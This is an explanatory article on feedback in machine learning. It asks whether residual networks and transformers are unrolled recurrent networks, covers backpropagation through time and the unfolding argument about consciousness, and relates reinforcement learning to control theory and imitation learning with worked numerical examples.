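# Feedback in recurrent networks and reinforcement learning, and whether residual networks are unrolled recurrent networks

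## Feedforward, recurrent and residual networks, and learning agents

A feedback system is one whose output or state returns to it as input. With a thermostat, for example, the heater changes the temperature of the room, and the temperature switches the heater on or off. In machine learning, feedback appears in recurrent neural networks, which repeatedly apply one function to a stored state, and in reinforcement learning, where a program acts on its surroundings and learns from the results. Residual networks, the standard design in modern language models, have no loop, so an input passes through their layers once, from first to last. Since 2016, though, several researchers have argued that these stacked layers amount to a recurrent network written out step by step.

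### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a function that combines many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by numbers called weights, adds one more number called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the sum:

$$y = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, while the inputs 1 and 3 give −2, which ReLU turns into 0. A layer is a set of such units that take the same inputs, each with its own weights, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can. In a feedforward network, each unit computes once per input, and no output feeds back to an earlier point in the network.

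Training sets the weights. In the simplest case there is a collection of inputs with known correct answers, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from those answers. An algorithm called backpropagation works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

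$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. For example, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained their image classifiers for up to 600,000 steps, using 256 images per step. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten whenever the error stopped falling.

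### One repeated step, or a stack of different steps

A recurrent network carries a state, a list of numbers, from one step to the next:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t; w)$$

Here $h_t$ is the state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input at that step, and $w$ stands for the weights. Such a network processes a sentence one word at a time and updates its state with each word. The weights have no subscript $t$, so the same function applies at word 2 and at word 2,000, and the loop can run for as long as the input lasts. But the state has a fixed size, so whatever a late step needs from an early one must fit into it.

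A residual network has a similar-looking equation:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Now $l$ counts layers instead of moments in time. $F_l$ is a small group of layers, and the residual block adds the group's output to the block's input. The subscript on $F$ matters because each block has its own weights. A network of 50 blocks therefore contains 50 different functions, with no 51st to apply if someone wants to run it longer. The input also enters differently, since a residual network receives all of it at the start.

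Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, describe this in terms of dynamical systems. A system is time-invariant if its weights stay the same at every step and time-variant if they change, and ordinary residual networks are time-variant. They also claim that a residual network whose layers share weights is formally equivalent to a recurrent one, which makes their memo one origin of the 2016 argument.

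### Why networks acquired shortcuts

Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the residual block because very deep networks trained badly. In principle, extra layers should never raise the training error, because a deeper network can match a trained shallow one by keeping its layers and adding others that copy their input to their output (the identity function). Gradient descent did not find solutions that good. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, against 27.94% for a plain 18-layer network. The deeper network also had a higher training error throughout training, so overfitting cannot explain the gap.

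The remedy was to change what the layers have to learn. Suppose the best function for some group of layers is $H(x)$. He and colleagues had the group learn the difference $F(x) = H(x) - x$ and added $x$ back through a shortcut connection around it. If the best function is close to the identity, the group only has to push its output toward zero, which should be easier than reproducing the identity with several nonlinear layers. The shortcuts add no weights. At 18 layers they hardly changed the final error (27.88%), but at 34 layers they reduced it to 25.03%, and He and colleagues went on to train networks of 152 layers. Because $x$ and $F(x)$ must have the same size to be added, the shortcut has to pad or project $x$ wherever an image network changes the size of its representation.

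It is less clear why the plain networks failed. According to *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016), researchers usually blame vanishing gradients. Backpropagation multiplies one factor per layer, and a long product of small factors leaves the early layers with almost no gradient. Kaiming He and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the cause, because their plain networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signal at each layer, and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but did not explain why.

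The shortcut does in any case give the gradient a direct route. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, write the gradient at layer $l$ of an $L$-layer network as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L} \cdot \prod_{j=l}^{L-1}\left(I + \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial h_j}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying out the product yields $I$ plus terms that contain the derivatives of the blocks. The $I$ term carries the signal from the last layer to layer $l$ with no block in between, however deep the network.

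Greff and colleagues trace shortcuts of this kind to the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997, a recurrent network that copies its state forward unchanged unless learned gates alter it. Schmidhuber, one of those colleagues, co-invented the LSTM, so this is partly an inventor's account. Older shortcuts also appear in feedforward networks, some of which are cited by He and colleagues. The shared origin helps explain why the two equations look alike, but it doesn't show whether trained residual networks behave like recurrent ones.

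### The transformer and its residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture of today's large language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original model, and every transformer layer updates all the vectors in two steps.

The first move is attention, which carries information between positions in the text. From each vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets a weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and position $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. In a language model that predicts the next token, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. After attention comes a small feedforward network, which processes each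 position separately. Both moves have a shortcut around them. Leaving out normalization, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, define the layer in two lines, which in simplified notation read:

$$c = z + \mathrm{attention}(z), \qquad z' = c + \mathrm{feedforward}(c)$$

*Attention Is All You Need* describes its encoder as a stack of six "identical layers", but the layers are identical only in structure. Yang and colleagues specify that each has its own parameters, so the transformer follows the residual equation, with a different $F_l$ at every depth.

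Since every layer adds to what came before, the vector at layer $l$ is the embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs:

$$h_l = h_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{l-1} F_i(h_i)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no computation of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back, and that result stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this by writing the negative of what they read. They also point out that the stream must be crowded, because a feedforward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding neurons therefore outnumber those dimensions by about 100 to 1.

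The residual stream is therefore a state in much the same sense as the $h_t$ of a recurrent network, because both are fixed-size vectors that have to hold everything later steps will use. The Kimi Team call the correspondence between depth in residual networks and time in recurrent ones a "formal duality". It concerns how both kinds of network compress the past into one state. It does not require every step to apply the same function, as the stronger claim of a hidden loop would.

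Some of the largest models of 2026 have moved away from the plain sum. The Kimi Team replace it with a weighted one, in which each layer computes weights over the separate outputs of earlier layers. Moonshot, the company that develops Kimi, uses this in its model Kimi K3, as Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) applies it across groups of four transformer layers. In such a model $h_{l+1}$ no longer depends on $h_l$ alone, so the picture of one state passing from step to step fits less well. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, took another route and widened the stream into several parallel copies:

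$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ mixes the copies into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output over them, and $B_l$ mixes the copies with each other. With a single copy and all three set to 1, the update reduces to the ordinary residual update. Each layer still has its own function, as indicated by the subscripts.

Kimi K3 also contains a real recurrence, which runs along the text instead of through the layers. Ordinary attention stores the keys and values of every earlier token, so the store grows with the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that linear attention replaces this store with a recurrent state of fixed size. By Raschka's count, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. One model can thus be recurrent from token to token and residual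 from layer to layer, and the argument that began in 2016 is only about the layers.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. At time $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment and picks an action $a_t$ according to its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_t$, a single number. For a chess program the state is the board, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the agent's goal as maximizing the total reward over the whole interaction, so a move with no immediate reward can still be the best choice. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) contrasts this with supervised learning, which uses a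 fixed dataset with an explicit target for each input. An agent receives only a reward for its actions, and those actions help determine what it observes next. Often it cannot observe everything that matters and needs a memory. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) writes this memory as an internal state $z$ with the update $z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, where $o_{t+1}$ is the new observation. This update is recurrent, and the agent's last action is one of its inputs.

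### Fixed points and contractions

When a loop runs for many steps, its state may settle, cycle or grow without limit. For example, repeatedly applying the update that turns $h$ into $0.5h + 1$ gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 when starting from 0, and 6, 4, 3, 2.5 when starting from 10. Both sequences approach 2, which the update leaves unchanged because 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2. A state that a function maps to itself is called a fixed point of that function.

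The example settles from any start because its update is a contraction, which multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a constant below 1. Here the constant is 0.5, so each step halves the distance to 2. Repeating a contraction on ordinary vectors always leads to the same fixed point. Having a fixed point does not by itself guarantee convergence. The update $2h - 2$ also maps 2 to itself, but from 2.1 it moves to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.8. A factor of exactly 1 is not enough either. A quarter turn around a circle preserves all distances, and a point on the circle keeps circling forever. DeepSeek-V4's matrices $B_l$ satisfy only the weaker condition that they do not amplify differences, which does not make the layers converge.

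The first example can be written in residual form as $h + F(h)$ with $F(h) = 1 - 0.5h$. Its fixed point is where $F(h) = 0$, so the block adds nothing. The definition does not apply directly to an ordinary residual network, because each layer applies a different function and the sequence stops at the last layer.

### Where feedback can occur

Feedback can enter a learning system in three places. One is the network's activations, the numbers its units compute. A recurrent network feeds its state back through the same weights while it is still processing a single input.

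Feedback can also pass through the environment. An agent's action changes the world, and the next observation reflects the change. The network that picks the actions can be entirely feedforward, because the loop closes outside it. Whether the loop corrects errors or amplifies them depends on the environment as much as on the network. Similarly, when a language model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

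The last place where feedback can occur is the training process. Gradient descent always involves feedback through the weights, since each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. With a fixed dataset, the network's behavior doesn't affect the training data, but in reinforcement learning it does. In Murphy's description, observations, actions and rewards go into a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the learning algorithm uses to improve the policy. The improved policy acts differently, which adds different experience to the buffer.

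A single system can have any combination of these kinds of feedback. A feedforward policy that learns by playing chess has feedback through the environment and its training data, but none in its activations. A recurrent network that learns from a fixed collection of sentences has feedback only in its activations and weight updates. What does a loop add that a single pass through a stack of layers cannot? And is a residual network, whose update differs from a repeated step only by the subscript on $F$, effectively a loop?

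## Unrolling a loop, and what the unrolled copy leaves out

Unrolling rewrites a loop that runs for $T$ steps as a stack of $T$ layers. Layer $t$ computes step $t$ of the recurrent update, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t; w)$, so $t$ becomes a position in the stack instead of a moment in time. The loop reuses the same units at every step, but each layer of the copy has its own units and passes its output only forward, which makes the copy a feedforward network. All its layers use the same weights $w$, which is called weight tying. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Going in circles is the way forward*, a review of recurrence in vision, that every recurrent network with a finite running time can be unrolled this way.

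### A loop that computes parity

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A recurrent network can compute it with a state of one bit. The network needs the operation XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are equal:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus x_t, \qquad h_1 = 0$$

On the string 1011 the state starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 0 and 1. The final 1 is correct, since the string has three ones. Two ReLU units are enough for a step:

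$$h \oplus x = \mathrm{ReLU}(h + x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h + x - 1)$$

If exactly one of the bits is 1, this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and if both are 1, it gives 2 − 2 = 0. The whole network has eight numbers (four input weights, two biases and two output weights) and handles strings of any length.

Unrolled for four steps, it becomes

$$h_5 = (((h_1 \oplus x_1) \oplus x_2) \oplus x_3) \oplus x_4$$

This copy has four layers with two ReLU units each, and the same eight numbers appear in every layer. It gives the same output as the loop for all 16 strings of four bits, because it does the same arithmetic in the same order. It also works for shorter strings if the user pads them with zeros, since XOR with 0 doesn't change the state.

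The unrolled copy has no input for a fifth bit. If it receives only the first four bits of each five-bit string, it gives the right answer for 16 of the 32 strings, which is no better than guessing. Handling the fifth bit would require another layer in the copy, but only another pass through the loop. The loop can also stop early, because after two bits its state is already their parity. The copy computes the same value in its second layer, but a user can read it only if the builder has added an output there. For a string of 1,000 bits, the loop still has two ReLU units, while the copy needs 2,000.

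The shared weights matter most when the network has to learn the rule from examples. If the four layers are untied and every training string has a 0 in fourth place, the weights that multiply $x_4$ get a gradient of zero on every example. They keep their random starting values, so the trained network may well fail on 1111. With tied weights, what the network learns about a 1 in the first three places also applies in the fourth. An untied stack can represent the parity rule too, but its design doesn't require all four layers to learn the same rule.

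### Training on the unrolled copy

The usual way to train a recurrent network is backpropagation through time, which is ordinary backpropagation on the unrolled copy. The algorithm first runs the network for $T$ steps and stores every state. Because one weight acts at every step, its gradient is a sum of $T$ terms. If the loss depends only on the final state, the sum is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{T+1}} \left( \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_{s+1}}{\partial h_s} \right) \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial w}$$

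where the last factor is the effect of the weight at step $t$ alone. The product in the middle carries the error back from the end of the run to step $t$, with one factor for each step in between.

That product causes trouble in long runs. In the simplest recurrent network, $h_{t+1} = a h_t + x_t$, the derivative of each step is $a$. Over 50 steps the product is $a^{50}$, which is about 0.005 for $a = 0.9$ and about 117 for $a = 1.1$. With $a = 0.9$ the gradient vanishes, and an error at the end produces almost no correction to how the network handled its early inputs. With $a = 1.1$ it explodes, so a small change in the starting state changes the result a lot, and a step of gradient descent can easily overshoot.

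Deep feedforward networks have the same kind of product, but their factors can offset each other, whereas the linear loop multiplies by the same number every time. For example, if 25 layers have a derivative of 0.9 and 25 have 1.1, the product is about 0.78.

The product also measures how much the first input still affects the state. When $a = 0.9$, the update is a contraction, so the difference made by the first input shrinks at every step. Such a loop cannot compute parity over long strings, because changing the first bit must flip the answer however many bits follow. The XOR step avoids this. For a state between 0 and 1, its derivative is 1 when the input bit is 0 and −1 when the input bit is 1, so the product has size 1 at any length and changes sign with each later 1 in the string.

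A step of the residual form $h + F(h, x)$ contributes a factor $1 + F'$ to the gradient, where the 1 comes from the identity term and $F'$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to the state. If $F'$ is 0.01 at every step, the product over 50 steps is about 1.6, compared with $10^{-100}$ without the identity term. If $F'$ is $-0.01$, the product is about 0.6. The product can still become very small or very large, since it is about 0.005 for $F' = -0.1$ and 117 for $F' = 0.1$. The identity term therefore makes training easier mainly for networks whose steps make only small changes to the state.

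Another complaint, from Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, is that backpropagation through time optimizes the output only at the steps where the loss measures it, so the network's state may be right at that moment and diverge immediately afterwards. For example, the update $2h - 2$ moves away from its fixed point at 2. Starting from 2.001, it reaches only 2.064 after six steps, which a loss measured at step six would barely penalize, but by step ten it has passed 3. They suspect that recurrent vision models will need a training method that shapes the dynamics directly. They also note that the unrolled copy takes more computing resources to train with every added step, and that brains are unlikely to keep a separate copy of each connection for each moment.

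### What the loop saves in use

Once a recurrent network is trained, it no longer needs its unrolled copy. A brain or chip can reuse the same connections at every step, so van Bergen and Kriegeskorte do not consider the two networks equivalent in deployment. They care whether a network is realistic, meaning that it fits into the animal's skull or onto the available hardware. Some recurrent networks remain realistic when unrolled, but others become far too deep.

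Sometimes no finite copy is complete. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte give the example of the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking things like moving objects from noisy measurements. At each moment it predicts the next state with a fixed rule and corrects the prediction with the new measurement, for as long as measurements arrive. A full copy would need infinitely many layers, and a finite one can only approximate the filter with a limited window of memory.

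The reverse translation doesn't always work either, because a deep feedforward network shrinks into a loop only if it can get its result by applying one function repeatedly. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte regard feedforward networks as recurrent networks whose feedback connections all have weight zero, but a network described this way still has just as many layers. They also concede that, for every vision task on which recurrent models have done better, an equally good feedforward model may exist. Their case for recurrence therefore rests mostly on efficiency and flexibility.

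### Spending more time on hard images

Spoerer, Kietzmann, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, which compared recurrent and feedforward image classifiers. Their baseline has seven convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the whole image. In the recurrent version, each layer also receives its own output from the previous time step. This network runs for eight steps, receiving the same image and producing a classification at each one. Training minimized the average loss over all eight classifications, which rewards the network for being right early.

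The extra connections add parameters (weights and biases), so Spoerer and colleagues also enlarged the feedforward network in three ways. They trained every network on ImageNet and on ecoset, an image collection meant to better match what people see in everyday life.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward baseline | 11.0 | 58.42% | 64.25% |
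| Feedforward, larger filters | 39.8 | 56.46% | 62.81% |
| Feedforward, more filters | 40.0 | 60.34% | 66.54% |
| Feedforward, more layers | 28.9 | 62.68% | 68.36% |
| Recurrent, eight steps | 28.9 | 64.37% | 69.98% |

The recurrent network beat the best feedforward one by about 1.5 percentage points with the same number of parameters. It also used more computation, so Spoerer and colleagues compared the networks again at equal computation. They let the recurrent network stop as soon as its classification was confident enough. They measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one category and rises as the probability spreads out. A stricter threshold makes the network run longer but raises its accuracy. At one threshold they examined closely, about half of the images needed only a short run, and the network was highly accurate on those.

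When the networks used the same amount of computation on average, the recurrent network was about as accurate as the feedforward ones. The one significant difference was on ImageNet, where the recurrent network's first pass scored 57.71% and the baseline scored 58.42%. A single recurrent network could thus replace several feedforward networks of different sizes, and it could run for longer than any of them. When Spoerer and colleagues fixed the number of steps for every image, the recurrent network was somewhat less accurate than a feedforward network that used a similar amount of computation. It matched the feedforward networks only when it could use fewer steps on easy images and more on hard ones.

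They also trained the unrolled network itself, with eight steps' worth of layers and separate weights at each step. It was more accurate than the loop, but it had 212.7 million parameters instead of 28.9 million, more than seven times as many.

Twenty volunteers decided as quickly as possible whether each of 96 photographs showed something animate. The step at which the recurrent network became confident predicted their reaction times better than the corresponding layer of the untied copy did. The recurrent network trained on ecoset also predicted reaction times better than all the other feedforward networks did, but the one trained on ImageNet was not significantly better than two of those networks. None of the models matched people's reaction times as closely as one person's matched the rest of the group's.

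Spoerer and colleagues used batch normalization with separate parameters for each time step, which they acknowledge makes their networks not truly recurrent. There are only about 60,000 of these parameters, and without them the recurrent network still outperformed the deeper feedforward network (58.6% against 52.5% on ImageNet, after shorter training). But the published network has no normalization parameters for a ninth step, so it cannot simply keep running indefinitely, as the parity loop can.

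### The unfolding argument

An untied copy has to learn its own weights and can end up behaving differently from the loop. A tied copy gives the same outputs as the loop by construction, up to step $T$. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) asked whether the difference between a loop and a copy with the same outputs matters for theories of consciousness.

Some of these theories explain consciousness by the pattern of causal connections in a system. According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and consciousness begins when higher areas feed back to lower ones. Integrated information theory assigns each system a number Φ, which measures how far the causal powers of the whole go beyond those of its parts. A feedforward network has a Φ of zero and, on this theory, no experience. Doerig and colleagues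 argue from four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in the study of consciousness are based on what people report.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot take brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because the link between the two is what they want to explain.

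Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory of this type is false if it allows that the feedforward twin is conscious, and that if it denies this, no experiment could support the denial. They illustrate this with an imaginary implant that replaces the brain's recurrent sound-processing areas with a feedforward circuit. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still reports enjoying the sound of rain.

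As stated, the second premise is too broad, because a feedforward network of fixed size cannot match a loop that runs for an unlimited time. Doerig and colleagues support the premise with theorems that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function. Proponents of integrated information theory had described both the feedforward copy and its limit before 2019. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* presents a feedforward network that matches a recurrent one over at least four time steps, or $9^4 = 6{,}561$ input sequences. Its chains of nodes pass each earlier state along, with one node for every step the network has to remember. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Koch (2015) state that the match holds for computations with a maximum number of steps. They accept that a feedforward copy of a human brain could pass for a person within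 that limit, and they call it a "perfect" zombie, a system that behaves like a conscious being but has no experience.

The time limit weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because any actual experiment ends, and a copy exists in principle for any known maximum length, as it does for parity strings of up to four bits. The limit refutes only the claim that one fixed copy could match the loop forever.

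Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, removed the time limit by weakening the definition of "feedforward". In one example, they replaced an AND gate and an OR gate that read each other's outputs with two gates in which signals between them pass only from the first to the second. The new pair has the same number of states and goes through the same transitions under different labels, but its Φ is zero. Each new gate still reads its own previous output, so it is recurrent in the ordinary sense. Under the weaker definition, even the parity loop would count as feedforward, because its only feedback runs from a single component to itself. Their method also needs a certain symmetry in the system's transitions, and without it the version with no feedback between components needs more states.

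Size is another objection. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022) warns that a feedforward equivalent of a human brain might take "supra-astronomical resources" even for a few hundred milliseconds. This looks too pessimistic for plain unrolling, because the network's size grows in proportion to the number of steps. At one step per millisecond, 300 milliseconds would take 300 copies of the brain, which is wildly impractical to build but far from astronomical. Doerig and colleagues agree that such brains are impractical and think that real brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull.

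Other critics reject the remaining premises. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) object in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the argument would count equally against theories that explain the mind by its algorithms. One input-output function can belong to many algorithms, just as it can belong to many networks. A program could add 5 to its input and subtract it again without changing its output, and a giant lookup table could give the same answers as a person who thinks them through. If behavior is the only evidence, theories based on algorithms are as untestable as theories based on feedback. Usher and colleagues would also accept evidence from first-person experience and from the brain. They suggest, for example, disrupting volunteers' recurrent brain activity with magnetic pulses and asking whether their experience changes.

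*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) answered earlier versions of these criticisms. As Usher and colleagues summarize the reply, if a theory defines a mental process by its function, then a lookup table that performs that function also counts as having the process. The reply also contains a version of the argument that doesn't use feedforward twins, in which a computer simulation of a brain controls a robot. So the disagreement is largely about what can count as evidence, and the mathematics of unrolling cannot settle it.

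The mathematics does bear on another objection, which Usher raised in a talk titled *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*. He argued that the equivalence may cover only static functions from input to output, and may fail for patterns over time and for a network's reaction to structural damage. In the parity network, damage can make the loop and its unrolled copy give different results. If the second ReLU unit fails and always outputs 0, the step computes $h + x$, so the loop counts the ones and ends at 3 on the string 1011. If the same unit fails only in the third layer of the copy, the state runs 1, 1, 2, and the intact fourth layer then computes 3 − 4 = −1.

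Doerig and colleagues treat stimulation of the brain, by electrodes or magnetic pulses, as part of the input. A feedforward network could then match the responses to stimulation as well, but it would have to differ from the plain unrolled copy, and a broken connection is harder to count as an input. Similarly, a residual network runs for a fixed number of layers, so we cannot tell from its outputs alone whether it works like an unrolled loop. The evidence has to come from its weights, its internal states, or the effects of altering a layer.

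## Feedback through the environment

The loop through the environment can be written as a single equation. Suppose a feedforward policy $\pi$ picks the action $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, and the environment moves to its next state by a rule $f$. Substituting the policy into the rule gives

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

As long as the policy's weights stay fixed, the policy and its environment form a recurrent system whose state is stored in the environment instead of the network. For example, a chess program can compute every move from scratch because the board contains the result of all earlier moves.

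Unrolling 50 steps of this loop gives a stack that alternates between copies of the policy and copies of the environment. Training can change only the policy's copies.

### Open and closed loops

Consider an environment whose state is a single number that should stay at 0:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the action. Without action, the state moves 10% further from 0 at every step. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, distinguish open-loop control, which feeds in a sequence of actions fixed in advance, from closed-loop control, which chooses each action after observing the state.

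Suppose an open-loop controller assumes that the state starts at 0 and therefore plans to do nothing. If the state really starts at 0.01, it reaches about 1.17 after 50 steps. No other fixed sequence of actions would correct this error. If two runs use the same actions but start from different states, the actions cancel when we subtract one run from the other, so the gap between them still grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

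The closed-loop rule $u_t = -0.6x_t$ turns the system into $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t$, a contraction that halves the error at every step. It also handles unpredicted disturbances. If something pushes the state up by 0.01 at every step, the closed loop settles at 0.02, while the open loop reaches about 11.6 after 50 steps.

Feedback that is too strong can make a system unstable. The rule $u_t = -kx_t$, where $k$ is called the gain, gives $x_{t+1} = (1.1 - k)x_t$, so the state shrinks in magnitude only if $k$ lies between 0.1 and 2.1. With $k = 2.2$, the controller overshoots, and the state changes sign at every step while its magnitude grows by 10%, as fast as it would with no control.

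Delay can also make a good rule fail. Suppose the controller uses the gain of 0.6 but sees the state $d$ steps late:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t - 0.6\,x_{t-d}$$

With a delay of one step, the state swings back and forth around 0, and the swings shrink by about 23% per step. With a delay of two steps, they grow by about 0.4% per step, and with three, by about 8%. Each correction arrives after the state has moved past the point where it was needed.

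Most systems have a state made up of several numbers. Vernade and colleagues write the linear case as $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$, where $A$ and $B$ are matrices. A linear policy $a_t = Ks_t$ then gives $s_{t+1} = (A + BK)s_t$. The state converges to 0 from any starting point if every eigenvalue of $A + BK$ has a magnitude below 1. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions, so they correspond to the 0.5 in the example.

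### Reinforcement learning as control of an unknown system

Control theory studied such loops long before reinforcement learning existed. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, divide control problems into two classes. In tracking problems, the system should follow a given path or stay at a given level. In optimal control problems, it should maximize or minimize some quantity without being given a path. For example, a designer may be unable to specify the right trajectory for each limb of a robot walking on two legs, but can set it the goal of moving forward without falling.

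If the designer doesn't know how the system responds to actions, the controller has to learn. Indirect methods estimate a model of the system and compute a control rule from it, while direct methods learn the rule from experience without a model. Sutton and colleagues place reinforcement learning among the direct methods for optimal control. Their main example is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly describes the whole field as optimal control with unknown dynamics, but it also includes methods that fit a model.

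The one-number system shows how the two subjects are connected. Suppose the controller receives a penalty of $x_t^2 + 1.85\,u_t^2$ at every step, for both errors and large actions. The best policy for a linear system with squared penalties is a fixed linear rule, here $u_t = -0.6x_t$. If actions carried no penalty, the best gain would rise from 0.6 to 1.1, which would remove the error in one step.

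Under the rule with gain 0.6, the total future cost from state $x$ is about $2.22x^2$. One step later the state is $0.5x$, and the remaining cost is $0.56x^2$. The difference, $1.67x^2$, is the cost incurred in that step. The future cost therefore falls at every step until the state reaches 0. Vernade and colleagues point out that this makes the optimal future cost a Lyapunov function, a quantity that control theorists use to prove stability because it never rises along the system's path. A learner that finds the optimal policy therefore also obtains a stable loop.

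Recht tested how easily different learners find a good controller. In one task, a controller pushes an object to a target position, and the state is the object's position and velocity. Fitting a linear model to ten observed steps was enough for a nearly optimal controller, while policy gradient, a direct method, needed thousands of times as many samples. Another task simulates cooling a data center with three heat sources that warm up by 1% per step and leak heat to their neighbors. A learner that estimates one source's growth factor as 0.99 instead of 1.01 may conclude that the source cools by itself and neglect it. The direct methods did much worse than the model-based ones here and often produced controllers that failed to stabilize the temperatures. These tests favor model fitting because the systems are linear and Recht's model-based learners assume this from the start.

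### States of the policy's own making

In imitation learning, a policy learns by copying an expert. The simplest form, behavior cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. This is ordinary supervised learning, but the trained policy then runs in a closed loop. If a cloned driving policy drifts toward the edge of the road, it gets a view that the expert, who stayed in the middle, never recorded. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it to even less familiar states.

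Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert, then

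$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the extra cost is at most 25, half of the largest possible total. The limit is reachable because $\varepsilon$ is an average over all steps. An error rate of 1% over 50 steps averages 0.5 mistakes per run, and they may all happen on the first step. Half of the runs then go wrong immediately, and each of these costs 50 if the clone never recovers. If the clone instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, and still never recovers, the expected extra cost is about 11.

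The remedy is to train the policy on the states that it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) for this purpose. The expert first produces some demonstrations, and the learner trains on them. The learner then acts in the environment, and the expert labels every state it visits with the right action. The algorithm adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far and repeats the cycle. Ross and colleagues show that one of the resulting policies satisfies

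$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + O(1)$$

$u$ is an upper bound on how much a single mistake can add to the later cost if the expert takes over right after it, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. With $u = 1$ and the same numbers as before, the main term is 0.5 instead of 25.

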